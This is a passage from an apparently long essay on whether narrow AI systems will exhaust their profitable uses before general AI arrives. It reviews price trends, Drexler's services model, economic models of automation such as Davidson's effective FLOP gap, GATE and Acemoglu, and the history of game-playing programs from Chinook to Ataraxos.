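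Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, gives a reason to be more cautious. Zhu adjusted the list prices of text and code models between January 2025 and July 2026 for capability, and found that the price per token fell by only about 40% a year (95% interval about 10% to 59%). It did not fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. At 40% a year, the purpose-built letter sorter would need 5 million letters after a year, which is not much of a change.

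Both results could be right, because they measure different things. Roodman tracked the lowest price of reaching a particular score, whereas Zhu estimated how prices moved across the whole range of models on sale. A customer who switches to the cheapest adequate model whenever one appears should pay much less than one who keeps the same model, but insurance companies probably don't switch that quickly.

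Neither figure is the price of a finished piece of work. Zhu also tried to estimate this price and could not establish that it had fallen, but the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest and could not be used to test Epoch AI's result. A reader of Roodman and Bye made the related point that the price of completed work includes failed attempts, checking, and paying the person who signs off on the result, and these may get cheaper much more slowly than the model does.

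This is a fair objection to Epoch AI's figure, but it also weakens the case for narrow systems. If an employee spends 50 cents' worth of time checking each letter, saving 0.9 cents on the model hardly matters, and the company should buy whichever system makes fewer mistakes.

Running costs are therefore a good reason to expect narrow systems to survive in tasks that people repeat millions of times, but not to expect them to cover every task before a general system arrives, since most of the remaining tasks will be rare. Developers may also make many narrow systems after the general model exists, by compressing it. A compressed model that can only translate is still a narrow system by any ordinary definition. The uses of narrow AI could therefore grow fastest once general AI exists.

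### Whether Drexler's prediction came true

Barnett thought Drexler's model needed an update but was still right about a good deal. He credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system acting as a unified entity. This started a long argument in the comments.

One commenter thought the field had moved away from Drexler's modular picture, because a few large companies had each trained one large model. The millions of copies of ChatGPT were identical, and when OpenAI upgraded the model, every copy changed. The commenter also thought the copies had roughly the same values, and saw little reason to expect them to split into factions.

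Barnett replied that GPT-4 was very general, but it didn't make plans with other copies of itself or pursue long-term goals. It did a limited job when someone asked, which is what Drexler meant by a service. He conceded that it wasn't very modular, but a human assistant can also do many kinds of work, and companies still divide the work among several assistants. The commenter answered that selling the model as a service was a business decision, and that developers were already turning these models into agents.

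Another reader thought both had misunderstood Drexler, who had never predicted that many companies would develop the services. Drexler had apparently said he could easily imagine all the services being housed on one floor of DeepMind's building.

Much of the disagreement arose because Barnett was looking at how people use AI and the commenter at how developers build it. Barnett was right that people mostly asked GPT-4 for limited pieces of work, and the commenter was right that developers had stopped building a separate system for each service. Whether narrow AI will run out of uses depends more on how developers build AI than on how people use it.

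The commenter exaggerated how few models there would be. Zhu found prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers between February 2024 and August 2026. But these are competing models for text and code, which is very different from having thousands of specialists that each do a different job.

### The bitter lesson

Another argument for general systems comes from the history of AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), argued that the most effective methods over the previous 70 years had been general ones that could use more and more computing power. He called the lesson bitter because researchers kept putting their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped for a while and then held the programs back.

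One of his examples is speech recognition. In the 1970s DARPA, the American military research agency, sponsored a competition between speech-recognition systems. Some used methods based on human knowledge of words, the sounds of speech and the vocal tract. The winners used statistics and far more computation. Deep learning later improved on them with even less human knowledge and even more computation. Similarly, in computer vision, researchers first wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but neural networks that learned from examples later did much better.

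Sutton's explanation is that computing power keeps getting cheaper. Researchers usually work as if their supply of it were fixed, which would make expert knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But much more becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, and programs built around expert knowledge are often poorly suited to using it.

The lesson is about general *methods*, although people often cite it as evidence that general systems will beat narrow ones. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on search, one of the two general methods Sutton recommends, but it could only play chess. General methods could even help narrow AI. If the same learning method works for speech, images and games, a team can build a new narrow system without spending years encoding expert knowledge, so C falls and the general model needs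 more tasks to break even.

In 2022, DeepMind's paper *A Generalist Agent* extended the argument from methods to systems. It stated that generic models had also tended to overtake more specialised approaches when the generic models were better at using computation, in a passage quoted in The Daily Omnivore's *Bitter Lesson* (2026). This claim matters most for the title question, but Sutton's examples don't establish it. Establishing it would require direct comparisons between general and specialised systems.

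### Tasks that may require general AI

Some tasks might be impossible for any narrow system. AI researchers call a task "AI-complete" if solving it is basically equivalent to building human-level AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives common sense and understanding natural language as suspected examples.

Translation shows why language might belong on the list. Take the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." In French, "trophy" is masculine and "suitcase" is feminine, so a translator has to work out which of them is too big before choosing the word for "it". Grammar doesn't settle this, so the translator has to know how suitcases work. Other sentences depend on knowing about law, cooking or family quarrels, so a perfect translator might need to know about almost everything.

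A commenter called devi was suspicious of the idea. The term imitates a precise one from computer science, where researchers prove that one problem is at least as hard as another by showing how a solution to the first would also solve the second. Nobody had done this for AI. For example, devi had never seen anyone explain how to use a program with perfect language understanding to produce one that could prove theorems. The usual argument seemed to be that language and AI in general are both very hard, so they must be the same problem.

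devi proposed separating two kinds of task that people lump together as AI-complete:

- tasks that programmers will probably not solve before somebody builds superintelligence;
- tasks whose solution somebody could fairly easily turn into human-level AI.

devi gave perfect machine translation as an example of a task that probably belongs only to the first kind. devi did not expect it before AGI, but doubted that anyone would learn how to build AGI from a perfect translator.

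A single useful task of either kind would prevent technical exhaustion from coming first. If programmers can't solve a task before general AI exists, that task will still be left for narrow systems when general AI arrives. If solving a task would quickly lead to general AI, the last narrow system and the first general one would arrive at almost the same time. Economic exhaustion could still come first, because a task that no narrow system can do is not a profitable use of them.

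It is hard to know in advance which tasks these are, and the label "AI-complete" is not much use for forecasting if people can only apply it afterwards. Another commenter in the same discussion named mathematical research and programming as work that AI was not taking over. Language models now do a good deal of both, and people still disagree about whether those models are general. Anyone who had called programming AI-complete in 2014 could say today either that general AI has arrived or that programming was never AI-complete.

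Machine translation has also had mixed results. Someone replying to devi predicted that translation programs might eventually become indistinguishable from competent native speakers by finding patterns in huge collections of translated text, without understanding any of it. In 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched professional translators on Chinese-to-English news. Other researchers then showed judges whole articles instead of separate sentences, and the judges preferred the human translations. That fits devi's view, since keeping an article consistent takes more understanding than translating one sentence well.

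devi's prediction that perfect translation would not come before AGI has not failed, although "perfect" is a very high standard that no professional translator meets either. Meanwhile, translation has become one of the many things a general-purpose model can do, so a single-purpose program no longer has to get there first.

devi was less successful in treating translation as a dead end for general AI, since the transformer came out of work on translation. Developers did not need to wait for a perfect translator, because the network design was useful long before the translations were perfect.

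## Economic models of the gap between partial and full automation

Barnett's argument about cost involves a list of tasks, each with its own price. Economists who study automation treat the whole economy as such a list. Driving, bookkeeping, diagnosing illness and thousands of other tasks together produce everything people buy, and people or machines do each one. As automation advances, machines do a larger share of the tasks.

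Economic models of this gap turn the title question into two questions about quantities: what share of tasks can AI do, and how many years will pass before it can do them all? If AI takes decades to get from 20% to 100%, companies will have time to find and install most of its profitable uses before general AI arrives, but if it takes three years, they will not yet have installed most of them when it does.

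### How tasks hold each other back

Tasks depend on one another. A builder with unlimited free architectural drawings still can't build more houses than the bricklayers have time for. As some tasks become cheap, the slow ones increasingly limit what the economy can produce, which economists call a Baumol effect.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy, worked out how much output could rise despite this. Suppose AI takes over a share x of all tasks. Output then grows by a factor of at least

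1 / (1 − x)

and at most

1 / (1 − x)^(1 + 1/b)

where b measures how strongly tasks hold each other back.

If AI takes over half the tasks, people can spend twice as long on each of the others. If AI only matches the work people used to do on those tasks, output doubles. AI can do far more of that work than people did, but on Davidson's best guess of b = 0.5, even an unlimited amount would raise output to only eight times the original. By the same formulas, output rises by a factor of 1.25 to about 2 if AI does 20% of tasks, and 4 to 64 if it does 75%.

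Economic exhaustion becomes harder to reach as AI takes over more tasks, because the remaining tasks hold back a larger economy and automating them becomes more valuable. A specialised system that wasn't worth its cost when AI did a fifth of all work could easily repay it when AI does three quarters.

### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson asks how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020 and includes the mental parts of physical jobs. He counts AI as able to do a task only if companies would profit from reorganising their work so that AI could do it, and could manage this within a year if they made it a priority.

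At 20% automation, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, because labour earns about half of the world's annual output of roughly $100 trillion. Davidson admits this starting point is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% too low because a single success, such as driverless cars, could reach it, and 50% too high because AI might already have transformed the economy by then.

He measures the distance from 20% to 100% in "effective compute", which is the amount of computation that goes into training a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles. The "effective FLOP gap" is how many times more effective compute developers need to train AI for all the tasks than to train AI for 20% of them. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.)

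Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times, but he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible because the evidence is indirect.

| Evidence | Gap, in factors of ten |
|---|---|
| Likely cost of training AGI, and the limits of AI in 2023 | less than about 9 |
| Improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 | about 5 |
| Brain size and ability in people and animals | about 2 |
| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | smaller than otherwise |
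| Possible need to train on much longer tasks | more than 5 |
| Davidson's overall estimate | about 4 (range about 1 to 8) |

GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough to cross the gap. Two 300-fold increases make a 90,000-fold increase, or nearly five orders of magnitude.

The estimate based on brain size is less reliable. People with brains 10% larger score about five IQ points higher on average. Davidson "heroically" extrapolated this, as he put it, to a brain ten times larger, which would gain about 120 points. He thought that gain would be enough to cross the gap, and that a model ten times larger might need 100 times as much training computation. But the order in which AI finds tasks difficult differs from the order for people, as Stockfish shows. Davidson acknowledges that limited AI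 might therefore be able to automate many tasks early, which would make the gap wider than the brain-size estimate implies.

Difficult reorganisation has the opposite effect. If a hospital has to redesign a whole department before AI can take over a fifth of its work, the redesign may not be worthwhile until AI is nearly good enough to do the rest.

Davidson's endpoint, which he calls AGI, can be a single general system or many narrow ones working together, and he thinks his model fits the second description better. If AGI is many narrow systems, as in Drexler's collection of services, it arrives when those systems together become able to do all cognitive work.

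### From a gap to a number of years

The time it takes to cross the gap is its size in factors of ten, divided by the number of factors of ten that developers add each year:

years = gap / log₁₀(annual growth)

Take Davidson's best guess of four factors of ten. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, developers cross the gap in 4/1, or four years. If it grows fourfold a year, they add only 0.6 of a factor of ten each year and need 4/0.6, or about 6.6 years. If each factor of ten adds the same share of tasks, AI's share rises like this:

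| Years after AI can do 20% of tasks | Tenfold growth a year | Fourfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 32% |
| 2 | 60% | 44% |
| 4 | 100% | 68% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% |
| 6.6 | 100% | 100% |

Both rates are realistic. Effective compute grows tenfold a year if the computation used in the largest training runs grows fourfold and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient, and fourfold a year if algorithms stop improving. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that computing power, investment, data and energy can keep growing on their existing trends until 2030. It lists tight regulation, nervous investors and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons growth might slow, and the automation of AI research as a reason it might speed up.

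The size of the gap matters even more than the growth rate. At fourfold growth a year, a tenfold gap takes 1.7 years to cross and a 100-million-fold gap takes 13.3 years.

Companies also need time to adopt new uses of AI. If the average company takes five years, then by the time AI could do everything, companies would have adopted less than 20% of the possible uses with tenfold growth and about 40% with fourfold growth. Economic exhaustion would not come first in either case.

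Davidson's own estimates range more widely. A simple calculation that includes only human investment gives average growth of about half an order of magnitude a year and a crossing time of eight years. A more detailed simulation with further obstacles gives a crossing time of about 12 years. When Davidson includes the help AI can give with chip design and algorithms during the crossing, the time falls to about five years.

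He ran the simulation 10,000 times with different assumptions. The median gap was about three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. After allowing for delays and sudden jumps that the simulation left out, he kept the median at three years but widened the range to 0.3–20 years.

If the cost of training AGI stays the same, a wider gap between partial and full automation makes AGI arrive sooner, because useful partial automation starts earlier and speeds up the AI research needed for full automation. If narrow systems spread quickly through chip design and programming, they could therefore have less time to spread through other fields before AGI arrives.

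Davidson concludes from this that it is hard to believe three things at once: that AI short of AGI will be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, that AGI won't be extremely expensive to train, and that decades will separate the two. If AI short of AGI were that valuable, investors would spend heavily on larger training runs, and AGI would follow within about ten years. Anyone who expects narrow AI to run out of applications first therefore has to explain why that spending wouldn't produce AGI. AGI could be extremely expensive to train, or progress could depend on something that money can't quickly buy, such as data about physical work. Davidson's model leaves out data.

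### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, uses Davidson's gap and adds a planner who decides how much the world spends on computers, research and everything else. The planner can see future profits and invests accordingly.

By default, AI can already do 10% of tasks in 2025, when the largest training run takes about 5 × 10^25 operations. Training AI to do all of them takes 10^36.5 operations' worth of effective compute, nearly 11 factors of ten more. AI makes no progress on new tasks for the first 45% of that distance. Over the remaining 55%, or about 5.9 factors of ten, its share rises steadily:

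share of tasks = 10% + 90% × (d / 5.9)

Here d is the number of factors of ten that developers have added since the rise began. Halfway through the rise, AI can do 55% of tasks. Going from 20% to 100% of tasks takes about 5.3 factors of ten, compared with Davidson's four. Adding that many would take 5.3 or 8.8 years at the growth rates in the example above.

The estimate that AGI takes 10^36.5 operations comes from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and Epoch AI lets users choose any value from 10^33 to 10^41. 55% of the distance is about four factors of ten at the low end and more than eight at the high end, so GATE cannot narrow Davidson's range much.

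Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) reports that even under conservative assumptions, the world could within two decades build up enough effective compute to automate most tasks. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, were surprised by how early the economic effects began. With the model's default settings, the world economy can grow more than 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, compared with a recent average of about 3%. Growth above 30% a year requires AI to automate about 50 to 70% of tasks.

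In a more pessimistic version of the model, AI companies receive only part of the benefit of their research, investors don't know how far automation can go, and workers who lose their tasks never move to other tasks. Growth still reaches 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks.

Some of GATE's results are wrong. Its planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, whereas the largest commitment Potlogea and Ho could point to was $500 billion. They considered the default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and Epoch AI advised readers to treat the results as a description of how AI and the economy interact, not as precise forecasts. The results are too high partly because the model lets software replace people at any task, including physical ones, without robots.

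GATE also leaves out narrow systems. Epoch AI's modellers recognised that a smaller model might be cheaper for a simple task, but for convenience they assumed that the most capable model of the day does all the automated work. A 40% share for AI in GATE therefore means that one general-purpose model can do 40% of the tasks, while Davidson's 40% could be the work of a thousand specialised systems. In that case, narrow systems would be using up the uses of AI, whereas in GATE a general-purpose model would be.

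### Acemoglu's much smaller estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu also starts from a list of tasks, but expects far less. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates the gain in productivity, meaning the extra output from the same labour and capital, as

share of tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Daron Acemoglu's "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" starts with an estimate that about 20% of tasks are "exposed" to AI, meaning that AI could do them or substantially speed them up. It then assumes that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which is 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6% of all tasks. If AI cuts the cost of those tasks by an average of about 14.4%, productivity rises by 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66%, over the whole decade.

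The small number of tasks explains only part of the difference between Acemoglu's estimate and Davidson's. If AI did the same 4.6% of work at almost no cost and workers moved to other tasks, Davidson's formulas would give a gain of about 5 to 15%. Acemoglu's gain is much lower because he assumes AI makes each task only somewhat cheaper. He based the size of that saving on early experiments in which office workers used chatbots as assistants.

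Acemoglu's estimate suggests that narrow AI will not reach technical exhaustion for a long time, since 95% of tasks would remain. But if only 4.6% of tasks are worth automating, companies could adopt every profitable use fairly quickly. Economic exhaustion is therefore easier to reach in Acemoglu's economy than in Davidson's, although a fall in the price of AI would end it.

The 23% figure comes from a study of when adapting a computer vision system to a particular task would be worth the cost to a business. Many uses weren't worthwhile because a single business was too small to recover the cost, as with the bottling plants that couldn't justify a $40,000 camera. The figure is a reasonable guide to specialised systems but a poor one to general-purpose models, which a small business can use without building anything. Roodman also found that prices fell 13-fold a year, so a share based on the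 costs of early 2024 is probably much too low for work done in text.

The estimate of exposed tasks is also out of date. It relies on 2023 judgements of what the language models of that time could help with. Those models could not do original mathematics, but by 2026 AI had produced the Navier–Stokes proof. The proof also shows that AI can make discoveries. Acemoglu's formula counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out the value of discoveries such as a new drug or a better battery. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but omits the most important ones.

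Acemoglu's formula is an approximation for small changes. It works well when AI affects a twentieth of the economy, but it cannot describe the approach to full automation, when AI would change the cost of nearly everything. Higher inputs would not bring its results close to GATE's. If the exposed share, the profitable share and the average saving all doubled, the gain would be eight times as large, or about 5.3% over ten years, which is still less than GATE's economy can grow in a few months.

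### New tasks

Acemoglu's calculation and GATE both use a fixed list of tasks. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) criticise economists for usually treating tasks as "finite and static", which implies that automation crowds people into fewer and fewer activities. But in the United States, as farming, textiles and mining shed workers, jobs multiplied in medicine, software, finance and entertainment.

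Autor and colleagues estimated that most current employment is in specialties that appeared after 1940. They compared successive editions of the index that census staff use to sort people's descriptions of their own jobs. The index lists about 30,000 occupational titles, and staff add new ones as they appear, such as "Technician, fingernail" in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. An earlier version of the paper, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2022), put the share in 2018 at 60%, close to the 63% that Cuéllar and colleagues cite.

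The 60% overstates how many tasks are new, because some of the new titles describe old work that had become common enough to need its own name. People looked after fingernails long before 2000, for example, and the title appeared when enough of them did it for a living.

Even so, the figure gives a rough idea of how quickly a list of tasks goes out of date. If 40% of employment was still in the old specialties after 78 years, their share shrank by an average of about 1.2% a year. At that rate, new work would make up about 3.5% of employment after three years and 21% after 20. New tasks would hardly matter if AI crossed Davidson's gap in three years, but if it took 20, specialised systems that covered everything on the original list would still miss about a fifth of the work.

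If developers mostly use AI to replace people, new kinds of work may appear more slowly than they did in the past. Autor and colleagues compared job descriptions with American patents from 1920 to 2018 to find out which inventions came before new kinds of work. Inventions that improved or extended what an occupation produced, such as solar cells, led to new job titles, but inventions that did workers' existing tasks for them, such as automatic mail sorters, did not.

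This evidence covers only human work. Autor and colleagues accept that automation may well create new tasks for machines, but they had no way to measure them. For example, the census doesn't record when one program checks another's output. Such tasks count as much as new human occupations when asking whether the uses of narrow AI will run out, so those uses could keep growing even if no new jobs for people appeared.

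### Hanson and slow automation

The economist Robin Hanson has long expected automation to be slow and piecemeal. When he asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had come towards human ability in 20 years, most said only a small part of the way, and he concluded that getting there at that pace would take centuries. Developers would automate one task after another, with no sudden change when they automated the last ones. In this future, the uses of narrow AI would be most likely to run out before general AI arrives, because companies would have time to adopt each use before the next became possible.

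Davidson says the automation part of his model is perhaps closest to a model Hanson published in 2000, so Hanson's pessimism doesn't come from an unusual theory of the economy. Hanson and Davidson disagree about how quickly AI will move through the list of tasks to be automated.

Hanson and Keller Scholl tested whether a revolution in automation had already begun. They used experts' ratings of how automated several hundred kinds of American job were between 1999 and 2019, and looked for job features that predicted the ratings. If machine learning had started to take over a new kind of work, different features should have begun to predict the ratings. The best predictors hardly changed over the 20 years, and they were consistent with older kinds of automation. Pay and employment showed no clear change in jobs that became more automated.

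This is good evidence against claims, common in the 2010s, that machine learning was already transforming work, but weak evidence about what comes next, because the data end before companies began to use large language models. GATE also predicts a slow start, since AI makes no progress on new tasks until it reaches the beginning of the gap. Hanson's estimate of centuries has held up less well, because it assumed that research would continue at its old pace.

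### What the models can settle

In these models, narrow AI runs out of profitable uses before general AI arrives only if companies adopt new uses faster than AI becomes able to do new tasks, for long enough to catch up. This could happen if, for example, AI could do 40% of tasks and then made no progress for 15 years, while prices stayed flat and few new tasks appeared. Companies would eventually adopt nearly every worthwhile use.

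In GATE, Epoch AI assumes that enough computing power and innovation will make any task automatable. Davidson assumes much the same. GATE's users can make investors fear that AI will stop at, say, 30% of tasks, but in the simulation it always goes on to 100%. If some tasks need data that nobody can collect, or a method that nobody has invented, larger training runs might not help. The models leave out this possibility, so they cannot show how likely it is.

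It is also not yet possible to check where the real economy is on the curve. Davidson expected the share of tasks that AI can perform to be hard to measure in practice, and a company's spending on AI shows only what it has installed. Low use could mean that AI can't do much, or that it can do a great deal and companies have barely started using it.

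## The record in games

Games show the progress of specialised systems more clearly than the wider economy does, because each game has fixed rules, a result nobody can dispute and human champions to measure a program against. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) traces the record back to 1951, when Christopher Strachey and Dietrich Prinz were writing programs for checkers and chess at the University of Manchester.

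### Solved, superhuman or abandoned

Researchers can finish with a game in three ways. They can solve it, which means working out perfect play. They can build a superhuman program, which beats every human but may still make mistakes. They can also lose interest in it.

Mathematicians solved Nim, a children's matchstick game, in 1901. Players take turns removing any number of sticks from one pile, and whoever takes the last stick wins. A player can tell who is winning by writing the size of each pile in binary and counting the 1s in each column. If every column has an even number of 1s, the player about to move will lose against perfect play. Piles of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, and every column has two 1s, so the player about to move is losing. So a player facing piles of 3, 5 and 7 can win by taking one stick from the largest pile.

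Checkers has no such formula. Jonathan Schaeffer's program Chinook became world champion in 1994, and it took him and his colleagues until 2007 to prove that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Chess programs have been superhuman for a generation, but chess is still unsolved and probably always will be. The number of possible chess positions has more than 40 digits, compared with 21 for checkers.

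A game is technically exhausted once a program plays it better than the best humans, even if the program doesn't play perfectly. Research exhaustion is harder to date. In 2018 Murray Campbell, who helped build the chess computer Deep Blue, wrote that researchers needed a new generation of games (reported in Laursen 2018, *Fortune*). But engineers are still improving the chess program Stockfish, and people still enter programs in board-game tournaments. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026), in *The 2025 Computer Olympiad*, report that one program, Athénan, won nine gold medals.

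| Game | System | Result | Play or computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Chinook, 1994 and 2007 | world champion, then solved as a draw | database of 39 trillion endgame positions |
| Chess | Deep Blue, 1997 | beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ | 200 million positions a second |
| Chess | AlphaZero, 2017 | beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws | 44 million games against itself |
| Arimaa | Sharp, 2015 | beat three strong players 7–2 | one off-the-shelf computer |
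| Go | AlphaGo, 2016 | beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 160,000 human games, then games against itself |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | beat the 2016 version 100–0 | 4.9 million games against itself |
| Poker, two players | Libratus, 2017 | beat four professionals over 120,000 hands | millions of processor-hours |
| Poker, six players | Pluribus, 2019 | beat professionals over 10,000 hands | eight days on one 64-core server |
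| StarCraft II | AlphaStar, 2019 | ranked above 99.8% of active players | up to 200 years of play per agent |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five, 2019 | beat the world champions 2–0 | 45,000 years of play |
| Diplomacy | Cicero, 2022 | top 10% of regular players in an online league | about 125,000 human games |
| Stratego | DeepNash, 2022 | third on a leading online site | millions of dollars |
| Stratego | Ataraxos, 2025 | beat the most decorated player: 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws | a few thousand dollars |

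Some of these results are weaker than they look. Sublime writes that AlphaStar could defeat any human player, but it ranked above 99.8% of players, which leaves room for better ones. OpenAI Five beat the world champions in a version of Dota 2 with 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. OpenAI ended the project without removing that limit, so research interest in Dota 2 faded before AI had mastered the full game.

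The history of Stratego, a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces in secret, is a good reason to distrust early announcements that AI has mastered a game. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) announced that DeepNash had mastered it. DeepNash ranked third among players on the Gravon website, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, maintain that people were still better than programs until their own program, Ataraxos, beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion.

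The match lasted 20 games over three weeks. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it again. Ataraxos scored 85%, counting a draw as half a win. It then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. These results are much better evidence of superhuman play than a place on a leaderboard.

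### How the programs work

The oldest method combines search with an evaluation formula that people write by hand. The program works through each move it could make, each possible reply, and so on for several turns, then scores the final positions. A simple chess formula gives 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The program works backwards from the scores to find the best first move, choosing the move that leads to the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on its opponent's.

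A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking eight moves ahead, four by each side, means considering 35^8 positions, or about 2.3 trillion. Deep Blue would have needed about three hours to examine them all. But it used alpha-beta pruning, which abandons a move as soon as one strong reply shows the move is worse than one already examined. If the program looks at the best moves first, it needs only about 2 × 35^4 positions, or 3 million, which Deep Blue could examine in less than a fiftieth of a second.

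This method failed at Go, where a typical position has about 250 legal moves. Worse, nobody could write a good formula for scoring a position, because a stone's value depends on stones all over the board.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned the evaluation instead. Each used a neural network that takes a position and returns two things: a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses both. At each step it explores the move with the highest value of

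Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result the search has found for the move, P is the probability the network gives it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves, and c controls how much the program explores.

Suppose the search has made 100 tries and c is 1. It has tried move A 80 times with an average result of 0.55, and the network gave A a probability of 0.5. A's total is 0.55 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.61. The search has tried move B only three times with an average result of 0.50, and the network gave B a probability of 0.2. B's total is 0.50 + 0.2 × 10/4, or 1.0, so the search tries B next. The formula makes the program check promising moves that it has rarely tried.

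After each game against itself, the program trains the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the final result. The improved network guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how AlphaZero started with random moves, knowing only the rules, and within 24 hours reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so each finished program was narrow.

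Games with hidden information require a different method. In rock-paper-scissors, no single choice is best, and a player who always picks rock will soon lose to anyone who notices. The safe strategy is to choose at random, picking each option a third of the time. When both players do this, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Poker's equilibria include bluffing with some weak hands so that opponents can't safely fold to every large bet.

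Programs can approach an equilibrium by keeping track of regret. Suppose a program plays rock against paper and loses 1 point. Paper would have drawn, so the program adds 1 to its regret for not playing paper. Scissors would have won a point, so it adds 2 to its regret for not playing scissors. Next time it chooses each option with probability proportional to its regret, so it plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If two such programs play each other for long enough, each one's average play approaches a third rock, a third paper and a third scissors. Libratus and Pluribus used versions of this idea at every decision in a hand of poker, together with search during play.

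The best poker methods reason about every hand a player might hold. Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible starting hands, but Stratego has more than 10^33 arrangements of the pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, the technical paper on DeepNash, explains that having so many arrangements made search unworkable, so DeepNash learned an approximate equilibrium by playing itself, without search.

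Ataraxos made search practical again by guessing the opponent's hidden pieces. One network proposes moves and predicts the winner, and a second makes the guesses. Before each move, Ataraxos draws several plausible arrangements from the second network, plays out its options against each one, and shifts its choice towards the options that worked best. To keep training stable, Sokota and colleagues allowed large changes of strategy early on and only small ones later.

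The same techniques produced programs for three other games, including the cooperative card game Hanabi. Others have also built strong programs with little computing power. Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained a program for Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden territory, in seven days on four graphics processors (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

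For Stratego, the cost of a separate system (C in Barnett's argument) has fallen from millions of dollars to thousands. Ataraxos could practise cheaply because its simulator processed millions of moves a second. The lower cost makes more narrow systems worth building, but only where a similar shortcut exists. Sokota and colleagues expect the method to work on other strategic problems for which people can build a fast and accurate simulator. A logistics company might be able to simulate its warehouses this way, but a diplomat could not simulate a peace negotiation.

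### A question from 2014

In September 2014, in KatjaGrace's reading group, the computer scientist Ashok Goel said that AI was good only at games in which players can see everything and nothing is random. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether anyone knew of a game with hidden information in which AI was much worse than people. He thought finding one would change his view of which problems are hard. Their discussion gives a useful test because the participants named particular games before anyone knew the results.

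Goel's example was Civilization, in which players build an empire over hundreds of turns. Christiano expected AI to be "wildly superhuman" at it if researchers gave it the attention they had given other games. Another reader mentioned a team at MIT whose program had learned a version of the game partly by reading the manual and won about 80% of its games against the built-in AI. Beating the built-in AI is a low standard, because game companies mostly want opponents that players enjoy beating. No match against top players comparable to AlphaGo's has settled Christiano's prediction. In 2024 researchers released CivRealm, a test based on an open-source version of Civilization, and found that both purpose-trained programs and language models struggled with the full game. Language models have improved so much since then that those results are a poor guide to what they could do now.

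The group disagreed about StarCraft. One reader noted that a program students had built in a few months had beaten a top-16 European player. The commenter lackofcheese replied that one win was very different from winning consistently, and that the best programs still lost every game to the human representative at an annual contest. Another reader pointed out that a computer can control many units at once far faster than a person with a mouse. Five years later AlphaStar reached the highest league under a limit on its speed. But though even a beginner can play on a new map, Sublime notes that an early version of AlphaStar could play only on maps it knew, and as only one of the game's three races.

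lackofcheese also named poker with more than three players. Pluribus won at the six-player game in 2019. lackofcheese had a second complaint, that poker programs did not learn to exploit weak opponents, and this has lasted better. Pluribus did not adjust its strategy to the people it faced, and neither did Ataraxos. They won anyway, because their opponents made enough mistakes.

The last example was Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which players can't see each other's pieces and an umpire tells them whether a move is legal. lackofcheese thought people were only slightly ahead, mainly for lack of research. There is no well-known superhuman result for Kriegspiel, but there is one for Fog of War chess, a close and more popular relative in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) describe the program, Obscuro, in *General search techniques without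 common knowledge for imperfect-information games*. According to an earlier version of the paper, it beat the top-ranked player on chess.com 16 games to 4 in 2024.

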